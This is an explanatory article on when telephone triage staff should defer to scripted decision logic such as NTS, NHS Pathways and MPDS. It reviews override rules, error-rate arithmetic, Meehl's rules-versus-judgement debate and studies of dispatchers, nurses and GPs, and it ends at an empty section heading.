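# When trained staff should defer to scripted decision logic: evidence from telephone triage

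## How a triage script works and what it means to defer to it

Telephone triage means sorting callers by how soon they need medical care and from whom. Ambulance control rooms, out-of-hours doctors' services and national advice lines such as NHS 111 in England all do it. The operator may be a nurse, an ambulance dispatcher or an adviser without clinical training, and has to work without seeing the patient. Most services therefore give operators a script, on paper or in software, that consists of a fixed set of questions and rules for turning the answers into a recommended urgency level.

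Operators sometimes disagree with the recommendation. They can defer to it, which means accepting it despite their doubts. They can also override it with a higher or lower level, or escalate the decision to someone with more clinical training. For decades, triage lines have had to work out when each choice is right, and the question has come up again now that some services use AI tools alongside operators.

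### One call from start to finish

Suppose a 61-year-old man calls an out-of-hours line on a Saturday evening because his chest has felt tight since lunch. The operator first checks for immediate danger by establishing whether he is awake and making sense, whether he can breathe well enough to talk, and whether he has turned grey or clammy. A bad answer would end the questioning and bring an ambulance. His answers are good, so she picks a main complaint from a list. "Chest pain" is the obvious choice, and it determines which questions she asks next.

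The questions come in a fixed order, with the most dangerous possibilities first. The patient is asked how bad the pain is from zero to ten, whether it spreads to the arm or jaw, and whether he has had heart trouble before. He rates the pain a four and says no to the rest. The software returns a medium urgency level, which means a doctor should see him within three hours.

Then his wife calls out that he had to stop twice on the stairs just now, which he never does. The script has no question about stairs. The operator can keep the urgency level on the screen, raise it to a doctor within the hour or an ambulance, or put him on hold and ask the supervising doctor. If he is having a heart attack, the level on the screen was too low for his condition, which is called undertriage. If he has pulled a muscle and she sends an ambulance, that is overtriage. He may be an atypical case, a caller whose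 decisive facts the script omits, cannot record or weighs wrongly, but she cannot be sure of that during the call.

### Three scripts and their rules on overriding

The Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS) would take this call through much the same steps. Dutch nurses have used it in out-of-hours primary care since 2011, supervised by a general practitioner (GP). They choose among 56 main complaints, and the software produces an urgency level after about five questions, according to *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*. The man with the tight chest got a U3 on a scale from U0 to U5. U0 means resuscitation and an immediate ambulance. *Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke* gives the other levels: U1 means an ambulance within 15 minutes, U2 a GP within one hour, U3 a GP within three hours, U4 a GP within 24 hours,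 and U5 telephone advice.

A Dutch nurse may raise or lower the urgency level, often after consulting the GP. She should record her reason, but the software lets her finish without one (*Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*). *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* mentions reasons as different as the nurse's intuition and a busy schedule at the care centre, so a Dutch override does not always reflect a judgement about the patient.

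In England, most of the advisers who read out the triage script, NHS Pathways, have no clinical training. NHS 111, its online version and half of the country's ambulance services use the script (Royal College of General Practitioners, *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*). In a letter to a coroner, NHS England (2026) put the volume at over 2.5 million assessments a month. A block of questions called Module 0 covers immediate threats to life. Module 1 opens with a picture of the body, and the adviser selects a pathway for the main or worst symptom. Each answer then determines the next question until the call reaches an endpoint, ends early or goes to a clinician (NHS Digital, *How it works*). The endpoint, called a "disposition" in England, is a type of care with a time limit.

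NHS Pathways works by exclusion rather than diagnosis. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the adviser keeps asking questions until the answers leave something that cannot safely be ruled out, and that sets the disposition. Meningitis, for example, has no pathway of its own. NHS England explains that over 100 symptom pathways instead include a check for a rash that does not fade under pressure in a patient too ill for normal activities. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* describes lay advisers who follow the script and clinical colleagues, mainly paramedics and nurses, who are free to combine it with their own knowledge. NHS England tells lay advisers to bring in a clinician when in doubt, and its letter does not mention any power for them to change a disposition alone.

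Ambulance control rooms use the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS). Jeff Clawson, a physician in Salt Lake City, devised it in the late 1970s and later ran the company that licenses its software, ProQA. Nearly 3,000 medical call centres used MPDS by 2015, according to EMS1's *Q&A* (2015), an interview with Clawson on a trade news site. In the interview, he insisted on the difference between a guideline, which permits an action ("you may"), and a protocol, which requires it ("you shall"). The dispatcher's questions lead to one of about 900 codes at six levels, listed here from most to least urgent: ECHO, DELTA, CHARLIE, BRAVO, ALPHA and OMEGA. In an example from Scott and Clawson's *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?* (2026), a patient over 35 with chest pain and no other cardiac symptom gets a CHARLIE code, but clammy skin or an earlier heart attack raises it to DELTA. The local ambulance agency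 decides which crew to send for each code and whether the crew drives with lights and sirens.

MPDS dispatchers can override only upwards. In *Green vs. Yellow*, a column in the journal of the body that maintains the protocol, Braunschweiger writes that ProQA shows in green the code that fits the answers and in yellow any higher code available. The agency and its medical director must first approve overrides, and many do not. When Braunschweiger asks dispatchers in his training classes whether their agency allows them, the answer is "invariably" no. So the remark about the stairs might lead a Dutch nurse to change the level herself and an English adviser to fetch a clinician, but many MPDS dispatchers would have to send the green code anyway.

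Criteria-based dispatch, used in the Nordic countries and other parts of Europe, gives the operator more discretion than the MPDS does. The operator still assigns the call to a listed complaint but conducts the interview from experience (Bohm and Kurland, 2018, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*).

### Counting the errors

Judging a script, or an operator who departs from it, requires finding out which callers were actually ill. Suppose 1,000 people call with chest pain, 100 of them have a serious condition, and the script sorts them as follows.

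| | Serious condition | No serious condition | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 80 | 360 | 440 |
| Low urgency | 20 | 540 | 560 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill callers who get a high urgency rating, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other callers who get a low urgency rating, here 540 of 900, or 60%. Each predictive value comes from one row of the table. The positive predictive value is the chance that a high-urgency caller is seriously ill (80 of 440, or 18%), and the negative predictive value is the chance that a low-urgency caller is not (540 of 560, or 96%). Predictive values also depend on how common serious illness is among callers. If only 10 callers in 1,000 were seriously ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 404 callers a high urgency rating, and only 8 of them (2%) would be seriously ill.

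The script has undertriaged 20 people and overtriaged 360. Researchers convert such counts into rates using different totals: 20 people are 20% of the seriously ill but only 3.6% of the callers rated low-urgency. Both conventions appear in the 18 studies that Bohm and Kurland reviewed. A Swiss ambulance study reported undertriage of 4.6% with a sensitivity of 86%, so about 14% of the serious cases had received too low a priority. A study of London's air ambulance reported undertriage of 19.7% with a sensitivity of 80.2%. London's published rate is about four times the Swiss one, but as shares of serious cases the two rates are about 20% and 14%.

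If nurses can override the script and they upgrade 100 of the 560 low-urgency callers, 10 of whom turn out to be seriously ill, sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% and specificity falls from 60% to 50%. The rise in sensitivity alone doesn't prove skill, because upgrades can never lower sensitivity. But upgrading 100 of the 560 at random would have caught about three or four of the seriously ill, so catching ten suggests that the nurses noticed signs of illness the script missed. Whether catching those ten justifies 90 unnecessary urgent visits depends on how much worse a missed heart attack is than an unnecessary visit.

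Scott and Clawson object to judging overtriage by the patient's later condition, though Clawson has a commercial interest in the question. A patient may be confused during the call and clear-headed when the paramedics arrive, and the dispatcher was still right to code the confusion. Their objection is fair for a single patient, but the overall rate still matters because a priority level that rarely indicates serious illness ties up ambulances even if each decision seemed sensible at the time.

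### Validated scope

Figures like these hold for the callers they were measured on. A tool's validated scope is the set of callers, complaints and conditions of use for which researchers have compared its output with real outcomes. A script can come into use across a whole country with very little validated scope. Dutch out-of-hours services had been using the NTS for years before anyone compared the urgency levels it gave callers with chest pain to their eventual diagnoses.

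*Aspects of triage for infants*, a review, reports that the content of the NTS comes from expert consensus. It also describes a test in which 116 triage staff used the NTS to work through 40 fictional cases involving children. Their urgency levels matched those of an expert panel 62.3% of the time, were too low 17.4% of the time and were too high 20.2% of the time. This is a fairly mild test because written cases state the relevant facts clearly, whereas a frightened parent might leave them out. The answers were also judged against the opinion of another group of experts. The review cites some evidence that, among real patients, children with higher urgency levels were admitted to hospital more often.

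The evidence for ambulance scripts is similarly weak. Bohm and Kurland reviewed accuracy studies published between 2012 and 2017 and rated the evidence overall as very low to low. Only one of their 18 studies was prospective. Only one covered NHS Pathways, and in that study the script detected 75.9% of the cardiac arrests that ambulance crews identified. That result doesn't show how well the script triages headaches or feverish children. NHS England also releases a new version of Pathways roughly every 12 weeks, so any published study describes a version that operators have probably stopped using.

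### The older argument about rules and judgement

Psychologists were debating fixed rules before triage lines had any. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared how well expert judgment and formulas predict from a given set of facts about a person. The earliest comparison came from the Illinois parole system. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of crime, were favorable or unfavorable for each of 3,000 men. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they were undecided about many of the men.

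That account of Burgess comes from *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), which collected 136 studies comparing a rule's predictions with an expert's, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The rule did clearly better in 64 studies, the expert did clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant something like 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the rule, yet they rarely did better. Their years of experience made little or no difference. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that a second review, from 2006, covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the clinician.

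One explanation is that a formula gives the same facts the same weight in every case, while people vary the weight from one case to the next. The choice of weights matters surprisingly little. Grove and Meehl cite work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others in which formulas with equal or even randomly scrambled weights did very well.

Recht has a more basic explanation, which is that the result follows almost automatically from scoring the contest by averages. Sort *N* callers into groups that gave identical answers *x*. Let *n*ₓ be the size of a group and *q*ₓ the share of it that is seriously ill. If *S*(*p*, 1) is the penalty for giving level *p* to an ill caller and *S*(*p*, 0) the penalty for giving it to a well one, the average penalty is

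*S*avg = Σₓ (*n*ₓ / *N*) × [ *q*ₓ *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*ₓ, 0) ]

Each group adds a separate term, so its best urgency level depends only on *q*ₓ and the penalties. If a missed case counts 20 times as heavily as a needless urgent visit, a group should get a high urgency level once more than 1 in 21 of its members (just under 5%) are seriously ill. An operator who knows only *x* cannot improve on this rule.

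Recht's conditions are a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. Triage meets the first well enough, since there are only five or six urgency levels. But a script like the NTS is based on what experts agreed on, not on measurements of *q*ₓ for each set of answers. In Grove and Meehl's terms, it is mechanical, because the same answers always give the same result, but not actuarial, which would require counted outcomes. Grove and Meehl expected that even a formal version of experts' pooled opinions would "almost certainly" do as well as the experts themselves. That is plausible, but it supports a script less strongly than the comparisons support a well-fitted formula.

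A caller falling outside the validated scope is also not enough reason for operators to trust their own judgment over the script. When clinicians objected that a formula from elsewhere might not suit their own patients, Grove and Meehl replied that a rule that beats clinicians by 20% in several places could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. They added that nobody had validated the clinicians' habits there either. They allowed an exception where there was a positive reason to think the patients were extremely unlike the others. Their argument is a good one for a rule with a strong record somewhere, but it does not support a script that nobody has compared with outcomes, because such a script has no demonstrated lead over operators.

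Operators also hear things that never get into *x*. Recht retells Meehl's example of a table that gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. Grove and Meehl took this problem seriously because many different rare facts may together affect a sizeable group of people. Braunschweiger describes a similar case in triage, in which a caller with a mild headache, an ALPHA code, adds that he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when this happens. That calls for a CHARLIE response, for which agencies typically send a crew with advanced life support, as Braunschweiger explains in another column.

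Experts see broken legs too often. Grove and Meehl argue that an expert and a rule are equally accurate when they agree, so an expert who was right in most of his overrides would beat the rule overall. Studies show that experts do not beat the rule, so their overrides must tend to be wrong. Experts fail to notice this because they remember the mistakes they caught and forget the ones they introduced. A real broken leg is an indisputable fact with an indisputable consequence. The headache comes close to meeting that standard, but stopping on the stairs does not, since a man may stop because of his heart or a heavy lunch.

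An advocate of overriding the script might caution against accepting the conclusion in full too quickly for triage, and the arithmetic gives that view some support.

The argument treats all errors as equally bad, but in telephone triage a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary visit. The nurses in the table were wrong in 90 of their 100 upgrades, yet they were still right to make them if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless urgent visit. Grove and Meehl conceded that many disagreements may not involve broken legs. The expert may be weighing the same facts as the rule, only less consistently, and a few sound overrides could go unnoticed among many of these. They provisionally advised overriding the rule only in clear-cut cases and setting a high threshold, but they knew of no study that had addressed the question.

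Meehl's answer to clinicians who insist that a patient is different was to track "the success frequency of the clinician's guesses" in such cases. A triage line can do this if it stores the urgency level the script assigned, the level the operator chose and what happened to the caller. Agencies that use MPDS can find every override because the codes for overrides end in zero. If a Dutch nurse leaves the reason for an override blank, the record doesn't show whether the nurse was worried about the patient or the appointment book was full.

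## London ambulance dispatchers who overrode the script upwards

Meehl wanted someone to count how often people are right when they depart from a rule. *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability* (Clawson, Olola and colleagues, 2007) did roughly that for a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service, which used MPDS, so its dispatchers could raise the recommended code but not lower it. The researchers compared calls raised from CHARLIE to DELTA, the next level up, with calls left at CHARLIE, and calls raised to ECHO, the top level, with ordinary DELTA calls.

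The researchers judged both sets of calls by what happened when the ambulance crew reached the patient. They counted cardiac arrests and how often the crew "blued in" the patient, which means driving to hospital with blue lights and sirens because the patient seems seriously ill.

### Why compare raised calls with accepted ones

Dispatchers who raise a code think they have noticed something the script missed. If they are right often enough, the calls they raise should turn out to be more serious than calls with the same recommended code that they leave unchanged. This was true of the nurses in the earlier chest pain example. Of the 100 callers whose urgency they raised, ten were seriously ill, compared with ten of the 460 they left at low urgency. The odds of serious illness were therefore 10 to 90 in the first group and 10 to 450 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 5. If the nurses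 had picked the 100 callers at random, the ratio would have been near 1.

An odds ratio of 1 means that patients whose priority dispatchers raised were no more likely to be seriously ill than other patients with the same code. The dispatchers' hunches didn't identify sicker patients, so the same response suits both groups. Both groups may still include seriously ill patients. If 3% of each group are, and that is enough to justify a faster ambulance, the agency should change the script for everyone with that code instead of letting dispatchers choose a few.

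### The result

Clawson and colleagues found no significant difference in any of their four comparisons. The confidence interval in the table is the range of true odds ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Calls compared | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to DELTA, against left at CHARLIE | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 41.14 | 1.000 |
| Raised to DELTA, against left at CHARLIE | Blued in | 0.89 | 0.34 to 2.33 | 1.000 |
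| Raised to ECHO, against ordinary DELTA | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 70.05 | 1.000 |
| Raised to ECHO, against ordinary DELTA | Blued in | 1.17 | 0 to 7.12 | 0.597 |

None of the calls that dispatchers raised to a higher priority turned out to be a cardiac arrest. Crews took the raised patients to hospital under blue lights about as often as the others. Clawson and colleagues concluded that these results contradict the belief that dispatchers can tell when a patient needs more than the script indicates. They also took them as support for the idea that automated, protocol-based call taking is more accurate than decisions based on a dispatcher's experience.

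Angelo Salvucci, an emergency physician and medical director for ambulance agencies in two California counties, agreed. He reviewed the study in HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS* (2007), calling it "good evidence" for structured protocols and comparing them to aviation's strict procedures. He wanted ambulance services to treat adherence to the script as a measure of quality.

### Too few overrides to tell

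The interval runs from 0 to 41, so the dispatchers' hunches could be worthless or could pick out patients at forty times the usual risk.

The published ratios can be used to estimate how few calls were involved. When none of the raised calls is an arrest, the upper limit of the interval is roughly 3.8 divided by the number of arrests expected among those calls at the ordinary rate. For the calls raised to DELTA, the upper limit was 41, so the expected number of arrests was about 0.09 if the dispatchers had chosen at random. If they had picked out patients at ten times the ordinary risk, the expected number would still have been just under one, with about a 40% chance of seeing none. The absence of arrests is therefore very weak evidence about the dispatchers' judgement.

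The blue-in figures are more informative, but still limited. For the calls raised to ECHO, the odds ratio, upper limit and p value together are consistent with about ten raised calls and one patient blued in. For those raised to DELTA, they are consistent with four patients blued in from somewhere between 70 and 190 raised calls. A tripling of the odds of a blue-in falls outside the interval, so the dispatchers probably weren't that good at choosing which calls to raise. A doubling falls inside it, near the edge, so the data are only weak evidence against an increase of that size. They are quite compatible with an increase of a third or a half.

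A fair standard for the dispatchers is that the calls they raised to DELTA should resemble those the script itself puts there. The same figures imply that crews blued in about 9% of ordinary DELTA patients and between 2% and 6% of the patients left at CHARLIE. Dispatchers who met the standard exactly would therefore have produced an odds ratio between about 1.4 and 4. The study could rule out only the upper part of that range, so it might have found the same null result even if the dispatchers were entirely right about which callers belonged at DELTA.

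A larger study that relied on arrests would need around 10,000 raised calls to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk, because the London figures imply that about one CHARLIE call in a thousand was an arrest. A study of a more common outcome could be much smaller. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024), an analysis of 1.7 million ambulance responses under the same script, counted time-critical interventions by the crew, which occurred in 6% of responses. At that rate, about 150 raised calls would be enough to detect a doubling.

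### What could have hidden a difference

The London data might also undercount correct overrides, because a faster response can prevent the emergency that would have justified it. If a dispatcher correctly senses that a man with chest pain is about to collapse and raises the call's priority, the crew may arrive several minutes sooner and treat him before his heart stops. He would then be counted as a patient who did not need the upgrade.

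How often faster help hides a correct override depends on how much faster the response is. McInnis et al. (2025) studied American ambulance calls for status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that needs urgent treatment. Dispatchers had coded fewer than half of these calls as high acuity, yet median response times for high- and low-acuity calls were within two minutes of each other. More than 90% of patients in both groups got a crew trained in advanced life support. If CHARLIE and DELTA responses differed as little in London, faster help cannot have hidden many correct overrides. Crews may also expect a sicker patient when they see a higher code and blue in more readily. That would have pushed the odds ratio above 1, but it was slightly below 1.

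A more serious problem is that a level such as CHARLIE covers many different complaints. If dispatchers mostly raised calls from its milder end, they could have picked out the sickest of those patients and still ended up with a group no sicker than the average CHARLIE patient. The 2024 analysis gives some reason to worry about this. Time-critical interventions rose steadily with the level, from 1% at OMEGA to 38% at ECHO, so the script does sort callers by need. But when the researchers looked for calls that could safely wait in a queue, they assessed each combination of complaint and level separately. A fairer test of the London dispatchers would compare raised and accepted calls with the same complaint and the same recommended code.

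The ban on downgrades also means that the London data cannot show whether dispatchers are better at recognising callers who need less than the script recommends. If a dispatcher thought a DELTA patient was barely ill, the call stayed at DELTA and was recorded as an accepted recommendation.

### The inventor as lead author

In 2007 Clawson, who invented MPDS, gave his affiliation as the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the script. MPDS was one of several scripts on the market, according to *An evaluation of 9-1-1 calls to assess the effectiveness*, a paper on telephone instructions for resuscitation. A finding that dispatchers cannot improve on MPDS helps to sell it and also fits the conviction that led to its creation. In IAED Journal's *Central to public safety*, Clawson recalls that his early years as medical director of the Salt Lake City Fire Department were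 full of dispatch errors, and he describes MPDS as the first attempt to solve them.

His interest is a reason to examine the conclusion closely, but not to distrust the numbers, and the abstract openly reports the wide intervals. The paper found no difference in a very small group of calls, but presented this as showing that there was none.

Four of the five authors later raised an objection that also applies to their own study. They co-signed *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025), a letter about another team's research on overtriage. Writing as "the stewards" of MPDS, they argued that many of the treatment and transport decisions paramedics make are independent of the patient's need as determined at dispatch. Blueing in is one of those transport decisions. If it is a poor measure of need in research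 on whether the script overtriages, it is also a poor measure of whether a dispatcher was right to override the script. Noise of this kind tends to pull an odds ratio towards 1, and the London ratios were about 1.

### Following the script and finding cardiac arrests

The evidence is better for a different kind of compliance, asking the questions as written. Andy Heward, one of the 2007 authors, had already studied this at the London Ambulance Service. *Does the use of the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System* (Heward, Damiani and Hartley-Sharpe, 2004) examined whether the script helped control room staff recognise cardiac arrest, where the chance of survival falls with every minute without treatment. It found that staff identified more arrests accurately after the service introduced the script. Identification also rose with compliance (r² = 0.65, p = 0.001), which accounted statistically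 for about two-thirds of the variation in identification.

Call takers received training along with the script, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Good supervision might also explain the correlation between compliance and detection by improving both. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls that facilitate or inhibit*, a later systematic review from 2021, suggests a mechanism by listing poor adherence to the protocol among the main reasons dispatchers miss cardiac arrests. Some dispatchers never asked about the patient's breathing. Others asked more about the problem the caller described before checking consciousness and breathing, which delayed both recognition of the arrest and instructions for chest compressions.

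Call takers seem to accept this. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, a 2023 interview study of MPDS users, one said she found cardiac arrest calls the easiest "because that's when the protocol actually works." Her remark implies that it works less well on other calls.

This does not settle whether dispatchers should defer to the recommended code, because a dispatcher can ask every question exactly as written and still raise the code after hearing something alarming in the answers. The script reminds dispatchers to ask for information they would otherwise forget, and an override lets them add information that the questions missed. Salvucci's recommendation to monitor adherence does not distinguish between asking the scripted questions and accepting the recommended code. Heward and colleagues' evidence supports adherence to the questions, but Salvucci was commenting on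 a study of overrides.

### A trial that used the hunch and the script together

In *Dispatchers impression plus Medical Priority Dispatch System reduced dispatch centre times*, Weiser, van Tulder and colleagues (2013) tested a "pre-alert", in which the dispatcher's early impression of a cardiac arrest counted alongside the script. The trial was prospective and cluster-randomised, so chance decided which groups of calls got the pre-alert, whereas the London dispatchers chose which calls to raise to a higher priority. In cases of cardiac arrest outside hospital, the pre-alert shortened the time that calls spent in the dispatch centre.

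This trial and the London study measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Dispatchers may recognise arrests sooner than the script would, which is valuable when minutes matter, even if they recognise none that the script would have missed. The drawback is that crews are also alerted early for patients who turn out to have something milder, and a time measured only in true arrests leaves out those alerts. If a service can stand a crew down once the remaining questions are answered, a wrong hunch wastes few resources. An override is harder to reverse because it replaces the script's answer.

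### Research since then

Nobody seems to have repeated the London comparison among ambulance dispatchers on a large enough scale to settle the question. Later studies of Dutch nurses who overrode the script for chest pain and stroke suggested the opposite, but nurses have clinical training that most dispatchers lack.

The closest recent work on dispatchers concerns their discretion more broadly. In Denmark, dispatchers can alert community first responders, who are near the patient and may arrive before the ambulance. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that dispatchers in the Capital Region sent the alert in only 57% of eligible cardiac arrests. The region has since changed its system to make the alerts more consistent. Such a low rate suggests that dispatchers apply a rule unevenly when left to themselves, as Meehl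 would have predicted. We can't tell from this figure how many of the missing alerts were mistakes, since dispatchers might have had good reasons to withhold some.

Any agency that uses MPDS and allows overrides could run a better version of the London study from its own records. The study would need several years of calls and an outcome more common than cardiac arrest. The many agencies that forbid overrides couldn't do this, because they have no calls that dispatchers moved to a higher priority.

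## Nurses with a script compared with doctors without one

In London, control room staff who followed the scripted questions more closely also recognised more cardiac arrests. Denmark allows a broader comparison because two of its regions have organised out-of-hours telephone triage in opposite ways since 2014. In the Central Denmark Region, GPs answer the phone and rely on their own judgement. They still had no decision-support tool in late 2022, according to *The Added Value of Using Video in Out-of-Hours Primary Care Telephone Triage*. In the Capital Region, around Copenhagen, nurses take about two-thirds of the calls to a helpline called 1813 and must use scripted triage software.

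Meehl's comparisons started from a given set of facts, but on the phone the operator has to collect the facts first. The Danish nurses have a three-and-a-half-year degree and a six-week introductory course, so the comparison is between nurses with a script and doctors who have more medical training but no script.

### Rating 1,294 recorded calls

Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, randomly sampled calls recorded in November and December 2016. GPs took 423 of the calls, nurses on the 1813 line took 430, and doctors on the same line took 441. These doctors come from specialities such as surgery, paediatrics and anaesthesiology, and only a minority are GPs. They can open the same software as the nurses but are free to ignore it.

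Medical students covered identifying details in the calls with beeps, and then one physician from a panel of 24 listened to each call. The physician scored how well the operator had asked about various topics and rated the final decision on a seven-point scale from severe undertriage to severe overtriage. Graversen and colleagues called an error clinically relevant if it fell on one of the two outermost points at either end, which excludes calls that deserved only a somewhat higher or lower urgency.

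| | GPs, no script | Nurses, script required | Other doctors, script optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant undertriage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Clinically relevant overtriage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Average call length | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |
| Poor at identifying the problem | 30.3% | 19.9% | 34.1% |
| Poor at asking the essential questions | 35.9% | 27.7% | 43.8% |
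| Poor at asking about medical history and medicines | 49.5% | 40.4% | 59.2% |

Nurses undertriaged about half as often as GPs and overtriaged about twice as often. Both differences were statistically significant, although the undertriage result is based on roughly 31 GP calls and 16 nurse calls.

Nurses did better than GPs mostly at gathering information. They scored significantly higher on the three questioning items in the table and on asking to speak to the patient when somebody else had rung, which was relevant in about one call in seven. Nurses and GPs were nearly level at giving the right priority to the symptoms they had heard about, with 25.9% and 27.5% of calls rated poor. This is what one would expect if the script helped mainly by making nurses ask questions.

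### Gains and losses per 1,000 calls

If a service that takes 1,000 calls replaced its GPs with nurses using a script, and the Danish rates carried over, undertriaged calls would fall from 73 to 37 and overtriaged calls would rise from 43 to 91. Each call would also last 107 seconds longer, adding about 30 hours of call time in total, or 50 minutes for every case of undertriage avoided.

If undertriage and overtriage count equally, the GPs do slightly better, with 116 errors against the nurses' 128. The nurses do better if one undertriaged call counts for more than 1.33 overtriaged ones. Few people would set the ratio lower than that, though undertriage as this scale defines it is milder than the missed heart attacks in the earlier example, since it includes calls in which the rater thought severe consequences unlikely. If mild errors are also counted, the nurses have 75 fewer cases of undertriage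 than the GPs and 120 more of overtriage, and the break-even ratio rises to 1.6.

The sample gives only imprecise estimates. If the GPs' rates are held fixed, the confidence intervals range from 5 to 53 fewer undertriaged calls and from 9 to 117 more overtriaged ones. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, a service would call in more than 20 extra patients for each one it kept from being assigned too low an urgency.

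### Other differences between the two services

The GPs and the nurses differed in several ways besides the script. Central Denmark pays its GPs a fee for each service, which rewards them for finishing a call and taking the next, while 1813 pays by the hour. GPs in Central Denmark call patients in to a clinic run by their own cooperative, so they may think harder about sending work to their colleagues. 1813 sends patients to hospital emergency departments. The Capital Region also has more immigrants and a better-educated population, and the researchers had no data on callers' other illnesses. Nurses could pass a difficult call to a doctor, in which case the panel heard only the nurse's part.

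Comparing the nurses with the other doctors at 1813 removes some of these differences, since both groups served the same region for hourly pay and had the same software. Their overtriage rates were close, at 9.1% for nurses and 8.2% for doctors, and both were about double the GPs' rate. Overtriage may therefore owe more to how 1813 is organised, or to the GPs' experience with ordinary patients, than to the script. The nurses' lower undertriage rate (3.7% against 6.1% for doctors) could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The doctors, who could skip the script, were poor at asking the essential questions in 44% of calls, compared with 28% for nurses, and this gap is too large to put down to chance. But it could also reflect the difference in profession or the regular audits of nurses' calls. Nurses have to use the script but may not follow it closely, because they can steer its result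 through the answers they enter.

GPs on the panel scored GPs' calls a little too kindly, and doctors from 1813 did the same for doctors from 1813. The panel had sixteen GPs, eight doctors from 1813 and no nurses, so the nurses' calls got no such benefit. When Graversen and colleagues adjusted for this bias, most of the comparisons shifted further in the nurses' favour. They could not adjust the overall marks, in which GPs had a median of 7 out of 10 for professional quality and nurses had 6, even though the same panel had found fewer faults in the nurses' questioning.

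Another weakness is the measure of undertriage, which may have favored the nurses. The study did not track what happened to patients, so a call counted as undertriaged if a physician listening to the recording thought the urgency was too low. The same physician also scored the questions, and may have judged a call undertriaged just because it had obvious gaps. But the physician may also have missed some of the GPs' undertriage, because a rater cannot hear about a symptom that the GP never asked about.

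### Correct advice without the questions

To find out what call takers miss when they leave a question unasked, researchers need to know how the caller would have answered. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008) did this in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* by training actors to pose as patients. Over a year, the actors presented each of seven invented cases three times to each of 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres, making 357 calls in total. None of the centres noticed that the callers were actors. Dutch services had not yet adopted the NTS, and call takers had written protocols but no software to take them through the questions.

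A panel of GPs had agreed on 9 to 15 obligatory questions for each complaint. On average, the call takers asked 21% of them, along with other questions. With nosebleeds, for instance, they often asked about allergies or high blood pressure, which have no bearing on the urgency, and left out bruises and the amount of blood lost.

Six of the seven cases formed near-identical pairs. Within each pair, the actor told the same story except for the answer to one obligatory question, which changed the correct advice from staying at home to being seen that evening. The actor gave that answer only if the call taker asked the question.

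| Complaint | Decisive fact | Correct advice when the fact was absent | Correct advice when it was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Antimalarial tablets taken irregularly | 94% | 22% |
| Child who is vomiting | Head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |

In the seventh case, a child with a fever who could stay at home, the call takers gave the correct advice every time. Over all 357 calls they were right 58% of the time. Telling every caller to stay at home would have been right in four of the seven cases, or 57%. The centres would have looked excellent if they had been tested only with the harmless versions. Derkx and colleagues describe nearly all of the correct self-care advice as an educated guess.

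The guess is defensible. Most nosebleeds are harmless, and some of the GPs who checked the cases thought the version with bruises was quite uncommon. In terms of Recht's formula, an operator who knows only "nosebleed" is dealing with one large group in which few people are seriously ill, and low urgency may be the best single answer for all of them. Asking about bruises identifies a smaller group that needs a different answer, and an operator who doesn't ask can't make up for it by weighing the other facts skillfully.

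Staff sometimes asked the right questions but still gave the wrong advice. One call taker learned about the bruises, said something might be wrong with the patient's blood, and suggested seeing the doctor the following week. GPs rang back six of the fever patients who had mentioned their antimalarial tablets, and told four of them to look after themselves at home. A script's rules are meant to prevent this kind of error.

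One of the 17 centres provides some evidence against the importance of asking questions. Its call takers asked 42% of the obligatory questions, twice the average, yet gave the right advice in only 52% of calls. Derkx and colleagues could not explain this. The result may be due to chance, since the centre received only 21 calls, nine of which required a visit. It might also be expected if a single question decides each case, because a call taker who asks 42% of the questions will miss the deciding one more often than not. If that is the reason, asking somewhat more questions brings little benefit, and a script is valuable because it makes call takers ask all of them.

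Derkx and colleagues chose cases of low or moderate urgency, and call takers are known to do better with dramatic ones, so the 2% success rate does not apply to seriously ill callers in general. The study also had no group that was required to ask scripted questions, so it shows the problem scripts are meant to fix but not whether they fix it.

### Randomised trials of nurse triage

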